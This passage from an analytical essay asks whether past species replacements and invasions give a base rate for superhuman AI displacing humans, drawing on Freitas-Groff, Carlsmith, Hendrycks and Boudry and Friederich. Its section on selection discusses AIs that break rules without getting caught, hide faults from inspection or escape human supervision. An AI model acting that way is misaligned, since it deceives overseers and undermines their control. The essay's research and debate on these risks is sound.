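Studies of parrots and crows, which have unusually large brains for birds, have also found no advantage in having a larger brain. In *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, parrots with relatively large brains were no more likely than other parrots to establish breeding populations in the United States. Only the time since their first introduction mattered, though the paper calls its model cursory. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of animal behaviour on islands, cites a comparison of 40 species of crows and ravens in which brain size didn't predict which ones colonised islands. It also cites a survey of more than 1,900 bird species that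 found larger brains in island species and attributed them to natural selection. If so, some island birds evolved larger brains after they arrived, so the increase can't explain how they got there.

None of these brain-size studies measured what happened to the incumbents. A deer that settles on an island counts as a success whether it starves the native grazers or lives where there are none. As with introduced plants, the traits that help a newcomer get established may differ from those that let it drive natives out. The studies are decent evidence that flexible behaviour helps birds and mammals survive somewhere new, but not that it helps them displace native species.

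### Do larger brains protect incumbents?

Among mammals today, the cleverer species seem to be easier to remove, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence decided contests between species. Eric Abelson compared several hundred living mammal species in 2016 and found that those with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered. Small mammals with relatively large brains seemed to fare worst, according to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*.

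Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied how brain size relates to extinction risk in 474 mammal species. They drew 36 diagrams of how body size, brain size, breeding and population density might affect that risk, then tested each against the data. In the diagrams that fitted best, species with larger brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and species that bred this slowly were at greater risk. After adjusting for breeding and population density, the team found that brain size itself made no difference to risk across mammals overall. In primates, however, larger brains still went with greater risk after these adjustments.

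Such diagrams can show that an explanation fits, but they can't prove that the causes run in the direction of the arrows. The sample also had too few rodents and bats. The explanation is plausible, though, because slow breeders have trouble replacing adults that people kill. The link between slow breeding and risk held among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. It didn't appear among 40 species threatened mainly by habitat loss, but only 11 of those were officially at risk, too few to be conclusive.

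Fossils suggest that large brains used to be an advantage. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a later study by Abelson of cats, dogs, bears and their relatives over the last 40 million years. Species with brains twice as large had considerably lower odds of extinction, except among the largest 10% of species, where brain size made little difference. Abelson thinks humans reversed the pattern.

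His two results are about different sets of animals, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks. But the reversal makes sense in terms of fitness. A flexible animal can find other food when its usual prey disappears, which helps in a bad decade. Flexibility is less useful against hunting and logging, while the slow breeding that comes with a large brain becomes a serious handicap. The other great apes are among the most intelligent animals alive, and every one of their species is endangered or critically endangered.

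This weakens the idea that intelligence is an advantage in every contest. But it does little to reassure anyone worried about AI, because the large-brained mammals are losing to a far more intelligent species.

### Brains and replacements in the past

The best-known claim that intelligence decided a replacement concerns South America. In *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973), the psychologist Harry Jerison argued that northern hoofed mammals and their predators had evolved larger brains in response to each other, while South America's hoofed mammals, living in isolation, had not. On this account, the natives lost because they were less intelligent than the mammals that arrived from the north.

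Leonard Radinsky challenged the claim in 1981 using casts of the inside of extinct animals' skulls, which show roughly how large the brain was. For their body size, the South American hoofed mammals had brains in much the same range as their northern counterparts, so brain size could hardly explain why the South American mammals died out.

These comparisons are sensitive to errors in body weight, which palaeontologists have to estimate from an extinct animal's bones. If they overestimate the weight by a factor of two, they will expect a brain about 59% too large, and the animal's relative brain size will seem 37% smaller than it was. A worse problem for Jerison's explanation is that many of the southern natives disappeared before most of the northern mammals arrived, so those later arrivals can't have outwitted them.

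Intelligence can't explain how mammals filled the niches that dinosaurs had left, because mammals evolved large bodies before they evolved large brains. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues used CT scans to measure the brains of mammals that lived in the first ten million years after the asteroid impact. These mammals' bodies had grown so much faster than their brains that their relative brain size had fallen. Several groups evolved much larger brains only later, in the Eocene.

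Bertrand and colleagues suggest that brains grew once those niches had filled up and competition among mammals intensified. If they are right, intelligence may have helped newer groups of mammals replace older ones, many of which were dying out around then. This is probably the best candidate before humans for a replacement decided by intelligence. But the climate and the forests were changing too, and a larger brain was only one of many differences between the newer and older mammals. Much of the growth was also in brain regions that process the senses, which raises the same doubt as the lizards do.

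It is unclear whether intelligence explains why our own species replaced the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, and researchers still disagree about whether modern humans planned or communicated better, were more numerous, or benefited from a change of climate. Modern humans also partly absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding, so most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

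### Is general intelligence different in kind?

Someone could accept all this and still object that small differences in brain size between deer, or between lizards, are the wrong thing to study. On this view, human intelligence differs in kind from every ability in the earlier cases because it removes the limits that usually protect incumbents.

One such limit is speed. A predator that relies on inherited behaviour can acquire a new method only over many generations, so its prey have some chance to evolve a response. A human hunter whose trap fails can build a better one the same week. Machines might develop new methods faster still. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while modern computer chips can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. This compares components,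 not whole minds, and a computer may need many cycles to do what a brain does in one step. But a machine that thought only 50 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in about a week.

Planning removes another limit. A predator usually goes hungry before it can wipe out its only prey, but people can store food or grow more of it. They can also set out to eliminate a species they don't eat, which no snake or cat has ever done, and they have eliminated invasive animals this way on hundreds of islands.

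People also accumulate technology, so each generation starts with what the last one knew. Carlsmith points out that a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of the apparent power of the human brain therefore comes from very many people learning from one another over centuries. AI systems could pool knowledge more easily, because engineers can copy a program and everything it has learned much faster than people can educate a child.

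The last difference is the range of resources the newcomer uses. Some earlier incumbents survived because they could live in places the newcomer didn't use, as anaerobic microbes did in the mud. Humans farm the plains, cut the forests, fish the seas and dig up the mud, so their niche overlaps at least a little with that of almost every large animal. An AI that could use any source of energy and materials might leave even fewer refuges.

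These four differences make a good case that the earlier replacements understate what an intelligent newcomer could do, but some limits remain. People have all four advantages over rats and want to be rid of them, yet rats thrive in large cities. People have also been unable to clear the brown tree snake from Guam. Small animals that breed fast and hide well can survive even when a more intelligent species tries to eradicate them. Humans are large, breed slowly and are easy to find, so the rats' success gives little reason to expect that humans would survive too.

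### Chimpanzees and mice

Carlsmith thinks the argument from human dominance is "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent. If greater intelligence always brought control, chimpanzees should have had at least some power over the mice in their forests, but the main threats to those mice are owls, snakes and food shortages.

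He also notes that humans' control of other species has limits, and that people can reasonably dispute whether intelligence best explains that control. He considers it more important that people will be able to control much of how they build AIs, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Another difference is that developers train today's AI systems largely on human writing.

Intelligence seems to bring control only above some threshold, which would answer the point about mice. Chimpanzees use simple tools, but they don't improve them much from one generation to the next. Humans do, and once they could, their power kept growing without further brain growth. A threshold explains why humans rule chimpanzees even though chimpanzees don't rule mice.

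But if what matters is crossing a threshold, a large gap in intelligence isn't enough to predict who will control whom. Humans have already crossed it, so in a contest with more intelligent machines both sides could plan and build, whereas chimpanzees could do very little of either when humans appeared. There may be further thresholds that humans haven't reached, or more intelligence may bring only more of the same abilities, faster. Biology can't settle this because no other living species has reached even the threshold that humans crossed.

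Someone could still think that being much faster and better at the same things would be decisive. In human history, groups with better weapons and organisation have often conquered others that were just as intelligent. That is a reason to worry about differences in technology, whatever the case of chimpanzees shows.

As of October 2026, AI systems have some of the generality that the argument requires. The same system can write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any academic subject, a far wider range than any nonhuman animal has. But their abilities are uneven, and people still have to correct much of their longer work. They also do most of their learning in training, before anyone uses them, so they fit the idea of solving new problems within a lifetime less well than people do. And while an intelligent animal can find its own food, AI systems depend on people to make their chips,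 supply their electricity and repair their buildings.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has likened AIs to an invasive species. His argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is about fitness as well as intelligence. Natural selection needs variation, a way to retain traits across generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. AIs could meet all three conditions, because companies will build different systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

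Hendrycks expects the systems that spread best to be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first can't, so it will tend to win customers. Competition will also push companies to hand over more decisions and check fewer of them. He argues that even if some developers build AIs that care about people, less careful developers will build AIs that outcompete those.

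He adds that AIs could pass through a huge number of generations in a human lifetime. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are willing to break rules and that this lets them spread 10% faster per generation than the rest. They would make up half of all systems after about 48 generations. That would take nearly half a century if companies replace their systems once a year, but less than a year if they replace them every week.

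In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reject this argument as it stands. They accept that AI development might meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but think it resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Wolves had to survive on their own, while dogs had to please people, who kept and bred the docile ones. If companies and their customers choose which AIs to copy, they can select for obedience even in a highly competitive market, because nobody wants to buy a product that works against its owner.

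In the calculation above, suppose that people find and scrap 15% of the rule-breaking systems in each generation. The number of rule-breakers relative to the others is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.85, or about 0.94, each generation, so they gradually disappear. The competitive pressure remains, but human choice outweighs it.

This is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfish AIs, because selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and people are a large part of that environment. It is less convincing when the people harmed are not the buyers. A company may be happy with an AI that is loyal to the company and cheats everyone else. Selection by inspection can also favour systems that hide their faults. Dog breeders seldom had this problem, because biting is easy to notice. But if some rule-breaking AIs hide well enough to halve their risk of being scrapped, to 7.5%,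 their multiplier rises to about 1.02 and they spread again.

Domestication also depends on the breeder staying in charge. Pigs and cats have often escaped from people and done well without them, sometimes harming native animals. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and began to reproduce and compete without human supervision. They therefore disagree mostly about whether people will keep control over which systems get copied. Hendrycks expects competition to make people give up that control gradually, as each company finds that its rivals are saving money by checking less.

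## How many cases are there, and what base rate do they give?

There is no agreed number of cases because people disagree about which newcomers to count. Depending on that choice, the same biological record can give a base rate below 1% or above 50%. Freitas-Groff's 2023 estimate is a good place to start because he lists every figure he used, so it is easy to see how different choices change the rate.

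### Freitas-Groff's estimate

He asked what share of existing species dies out when a much more intelligent or newly capable species appears. He looked only at animals and considered four kinds of newcomer: humans, great apes, primates in general, and mammals that people have brought to new places.

He averages the losses humans caused over a larger group of species, counting every other species as zero because he knows of no extinctions it caused. For megafauna species, the average per great ape is (50% + 7 × 0%)/8, or 6.25%. The last column of the table gives the same kind of average across 450 primate species.

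| What humans did | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals lost | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| Megafauna genera lost (averaged over ape or primate genera) | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species projected to be lost within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Introduced mammals give low figures without any division. One estimate, based on the study of 220 islands by Blackburn and colleagues, is that each extra species of introduced predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while each extra plant-eating species adds nothing.

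These figures cover a newcomer's whole time on Earth. To get a figure for the first 50 years after superhuman AI, he combined two assumptions. If AI affects the world only as fast as a biological species does, the human figures fall to roughly zero, because the first humans caused hardly any extinctions in 50 years. If AI's speed depends on computing power, the figures stay the same, because he expects AI to do as much computation in 50 years as all the humans who lived before and during the extinctions.

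His 50-year results range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%. They differ so much because a few high figures dominate the arithmetic mean, while very low figures pull the geometric mean down. For example, the plain average of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is about 19%, but the geometric mean, calculated from the odds as he does, is about 4%. (A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so he replaces zeros with the next lowest figure.)

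His summary table and his section on species give different averages. For a newcomer's whole lifetime, the arithmetic mean is 8.9% in the table and 11% in the section. The 50-year means are 6.7% and 8.2% respectively. He calls the exercise rough, and these differences are small compared with the effect of choosing different cases.

He used the same method to estimate how much a newcomer takes from others. Humans use about half the world's land, but humans and their domesticated species make up only about 0.016% of living matter, so the answer depends heavily on the measure. His 50-year arithmetic mean is 6.0%, more than 400 times the geometric mean of 0.014%.

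### Are apes fair trials?

The great apes inherited much of their intelligence from a common ancestor, so the seven species other than humans are closer to one test of what a highly intelligent newcomer does than to seven. Counting them as one would give an average of 25%, instead of the 6.25% that comes from dividing by eight. If intelligence brings control only above some threshold, as the example of chimpanzees and mice suggests, the other apes never reached it and humans are the only test.

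Leaving the apes out creates a different problem, because they are more intelligent than nearly all their neighbours and, as far as anyone knows, have driven none of them extinct. Anyone who argues that a lead in intelligence is dangerous, but counts only the species whose lead did harm, will always find a high base rate. Excluding apes requires an independent reason, such as the fact that they don't accumulate technology over generations as humans do.

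Freitas-Groff also counts only living species, to avoid including very short-lived ones. This leaves out extinct relatives of humans, some of which may have caused extinctions. In 2020 Søren Faurby and colleagues reported that large carnivores in East Africa died out faster as the brains of early human relatives grew. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt the figure of zero for all species except our own.

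He is unsure whether his figures are too high or too low for AI. They could be too low if absolute intelligence matters as well as the size of the lead, or too high because humans may get to design the AI.

### What counts as one case?

The result also depends on whether one counts species or genera. For the same extinctions, counting genera raises the ape figure from 6.25% to 16.8% and the primate figure about eightfold.

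The base rate also depends on whether we count incumbents or newcomers. The 50% figure counts incumbents. It is the chance that a large animal species picked at random died out after humans arrived. If we instead count newcomers that caused a wave of extinctions, the rate for humans is one out of one, because they are a single newcomer and they caused one.

The 50% figure also combines regions with very different losses. Freitas-Groff gives losses of 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Large animals in Africa and much of Eurasia had lived alongside earlier humans for a very long time. Someone who expects AI to arrive suddenly might therefore use the higher range, while someone who expects people to have decades to adjust might use the lower one.

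Whole faunas are even harder to count. The exchange between the Americas could be one case, because one land bridge made most of it possible, or 81, the number of immigrant genera that Carrillo's team tabulated for the Pleistocene. But the genera on each continent met many of the same natives and lived through the same changes in climate, so their fates were not independent. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *c*, they provide about as much information as

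*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent cases. With an invented correlation of 0.2, the 81 genera would be worth only about five. The many extinctions involving cats, rats and humans are not independent either, because people brought the cats and rats.

Famous cases also tend to be dramatic. According to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades. Probably nobody would have written about the escape if all five had died that winter.

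### Counting the newcomers that failed

Finding a base rate requires counting failures as well as successes, which ecologists have tried to do for introduced species. *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe* (Jeschke, 2011) describes the *tens rule*, which dates from work by Mark Williamson and a colleague in 1986. Under this rule, about 10 of every 100 introduced species should establish themselves in the wild, and about one should become invasive, meaning it spreads widely.

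Later counts have mostly found higher rates. Jeschke and Strayer studied the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (2005). About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread, which makes roughly 25 invasive species per 100 introduced, instead of one. Birds and amphibians have similar rates of establishment worldwide. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a data set in which 49% of 1,466 bird introductions succeeded. For amphibians, Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues counted 206 successes and 165 failures, a success rate of 56%, in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (2012).

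These rates are probably too high because many failures go unrecorded. Suppose that 100 species arrive and 10 establish themselves. If naturalists record all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, the success rate will seem to be 50% instead of 10%. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, found evidence of this bias. They argue that studies can't properly test the tens rule, which Williamson helped to propose, without better data on failures. The bias is probably smaller for deer that a landowner released on purpose than for beetles that arrived in a crate.

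Researchers also disagree about what "invasive" means. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, tested the rule's second step with data on more than 12,000 plant species, using "invasive" to mean harmful as well as established. According to NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from an American research centre, the average invasion rate was 17% to 25%, but it was as low as 7.2% on some mainlands and as high as 33% on tropical islands.

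Harm can also take a long time to appear. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species, or about 10%, count as invasive. It cites a prediction that another 5,907 will become weeds, which would bring the total to about a third. An early count can therefore understate how many newcomers will cause harm.

Newcomers do better when people want them to succeed. Insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds establish themselves 61% of the time, according to figures cited in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, partly because people release them in large numbers. AI resembles these insects more than the escaped muskrats in this respect, because companies select their systems, pay for them and make many copies.

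None of these rates measures how often a newcomer displaces an incumbent. New Zealand has 2,069 naturalised plants and three documented extinctions of native plants. Even if a different naturalised plant had caused each extinction, only about 0.15% of them would have wiped out a native species so far.

### Other human species

Freitas-Groff mostly compares humans facing AI with large animals facing humans. A reader suggested that other human species would be a closer match. Their way of life overlapped with ours much more than a mammoth's did, and the reader thought AI might similarly compete with humans for resources.

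He largely agreed, but thought the base rate was very unclear. Of about 18 species in the human genus, he judged that perhaps one, the Neanderthals, had died out because of modern humans. One in 18 is about 6%, close to his average for other animals. He thought the evidence for similar claims about *Homo floresiensis*, a very small human species from Indonesia, was weak. The best paper he had found attributed most of the extinctions to climate change. As a result, he gave more weight to the comparison with other species, but left the human figure out of his estimate.

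The reader questioned the climate explanation because researchers now mostly blame humans for the loss of the megafauna. He replied that most human species had disappeared much earlier than the megafauna.

That is a good reason to doubt that modern humans killed them, but also a reason not to divide by 18, because a species that died out before modern humans existed could not have survived them or been replaced by them. At least four other kinds of humans (Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*) were probably still alive when modern humans were spreading through Eurasia, and none survives as a separate population.

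By this count the replacement rate is four out of four, but nobody has established why any of the four disappeared, so modern humans could have displaced all of them, some or none. Modern humans also partly absorbed the Neanderthals and Denisovans. The four cases are not independent tests, because the newcomer was the same species each time.

Other humans are probably the best comparison for niche overlap, but the evidence about causes is much poorer for them than for Guam's birds or Britain's squirrels.

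### The cases side by side

The table applies the same four questions to the main cases. Each row names the incumbent first.

| Incumbent and newcomer | Was the newcomer more capable? | Did it cause the loss? | What happened to the incumbent? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mammals; humans | Yes, at planning and technology | Largely | About half the species went extinct | Tens of thousands of years |
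| Gorillas; humans | Yes, at planning and technology | Yes | Reduced and dependent | Depends on the starting point |
| Neanderthals; modern humans | Disputed | Disputed | Extinct, partly absorbed | A few thousand years in Europe |
| South American mammals; northern mammals | Unproven | Mostly not | Many genera went extinct | Millions of years |
| Sparassodonts; cats and dogs | Unproven | No | Extinct | About 14 million years of decline |
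| Dinosaurs; mammals | Unproven | No | Extinct, except for birds | Sudden, after more than 100 million years together |
| Straight-necked turtles; turtles that bend their necks | Yes, at protecting their heads | Perhaps only filled vacancies | Lost from several regions | Millions of years |
| Brachiopods; clams | Yes, at surviving a catastrophe | Probably not | Reduced | More than 250 million years |
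| Cyclostome bryozoans; cheilostomes | Yes, at overgrowing rivals | Probably in part | Reduced | About 100 million years |
| Conifers; flowering plants | Unproven | Probably in part | Fewer species, still widespread | Tens of millions of years |
| Guam's forest birds; brown tree snake | Yes, at hunting sleeping birds | Yes | Nearly all lost from the island | About 40 years |
| New Zealand's plants; introduced plants | Varies | Rarely | Nearly all species survive | Still under way |
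| Red squirrels; grey squirrels | Yes, in broadleaf woods | Yes, helped by a virus | Lost from most of England and Wales | About a century |
| Anaerobes; cyanobacteria | Yes, at getting electrons | Yes, through oxygen | Lost the surface, survive elsewhere | Perhaps hundreds of millions of years |
| Ediacaran organisms; burrowing animals | Yes, at digging | Probably not the main cause | Extinct | More than ten million years |
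| Archaeal host; ancestor of mitochondria | Probably, at getting energy | No loss of the host | Merged, kept most control | Unknown |

In five of the 16 rows, or 31%, the newcomer clearly caused all or much of the loss. Adding the disputed and partial cases (Neanderthals, turtles, bryozoans and conifers) brings the total to nine, or 56%.

Neither percentage is a usable base rate. Biologists studied many of these cases because something dramatic happened, and no row covers a newcomer that died out soon after arriving. Humans are the newcomer in three rows, but a single row covers all 2,069 of New Zealand's naturalised plants. If each plant had its own row, the share would fall below 1%.

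### Weighting the cases

A forecaster can weight each case by how closely it resembles the arrival of superhuman AI, rather than including it fully or leaving it out. The following calculation is only an illustration, and its five extra cases are invented.

The forecaster starts from a *prior*, a belief about the rate before seeing any data. Freitas-Groff uses one called Beta(0.5, 0.5) to estimate the risk from past inventions. It has the same effect as adding half a displacement and half a non-displacement to the data. After *k* displacements in *n* cases, the expected rate is

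(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

With humans as the only case, *k* and *n* are both 1, so the expected rate is 1.5/2, or 75%, though a single case leaves this figure very uncertain.

We can add five other cases, one of which was a displacement. If all six cases count fully, the rate is 2.5/7, or 36%. If each of the five new cases counts as a quarter of a case, they add 0.25 to *k* and 1.25 to *n*, so the rate is 1.75/3.25, or 54%.

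| Weight of each of the five other cases | Expected rate of displacement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 36% |

Every row uses the same data and differs only in the weights, which are judgements of similarity. Someone who thinks only general intelligence matters will give the snake and the squirrels almost no weight and get an estimate near 75%, while someone who thinks any large advantage is relevant will get one near 36%. The formula shows how much this disagreement changes the estimate, but it can't be used to decide who is right.

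Even cases with tiny weights can change the base rate substantially if there are many of them. Suppose each of New Zealand's 2,069 naturalised plants counts as a thousandth of a case, and three of them displaced a native species. If the human case is the only other one, adding the plants lowers the rate from 75% to 37%. A forecaster who finds that absurd has to give plants a weight of almost zero, or count them all as a single case because they are not independent.

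The human case may not warrant full weight either, because people chose it as an example knowing how it ended. Without it, the other five cases at full weight give a base rate of 25%.

These percentages are not comparable with Freitas-Groff's 6.7%, which is an average share of species driven extinct, because the incumbents displaced here could survive in reduced numbers, as the red squirrels have.

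### Does a base rate settle the argument?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people use the outside view to end conversations. As Freitas-Groff explains the objection, forecasts from reference classes can work well even when they feel wrong, so anyone who offers one can dismiss every criticism as a mere feeling. Freitas-Groff replies that the conversation should start with a base rate. People can then adjust it by asking how much arguments about AI itself should change the odds.

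For example, suppose someone thinks the evidence about AI is five times as likely if AI will cause human extinction as if it won't. If they start at the arithmetic mean of 6.7%, the odds are about 0.072 to 1. Multiplying by five gives 0.36 to 1, or about 26%. If they start at the geometric mean of 0.5%, the same evidence brings them to only about 2.5%. The two means therefore still lead to very different conclusions after accounting for the evidence.

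He concludes that the historical record is consistent with a wide range of probabilities, including an existential risk in the single digits or low double digits of percent. Among the individual figures for extinction, only the share of megafauna lost after humans arrived is a mid-to-high double-digit percentage. He thinks humans may be a special case, but notes that they are also the most intelligent species, which could mean that AI is more dangerous to humans than humans were to other animals.

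His reply to Yudkowsky is reasonable as advice about how to use a base rate. But forecasters still need to make judgements about AI itself to choose the weights. They also risk counting the same evidence twice if they give the human case extra weight because AI is likely to be generally intelligent, then raise the odds again for the same reason.
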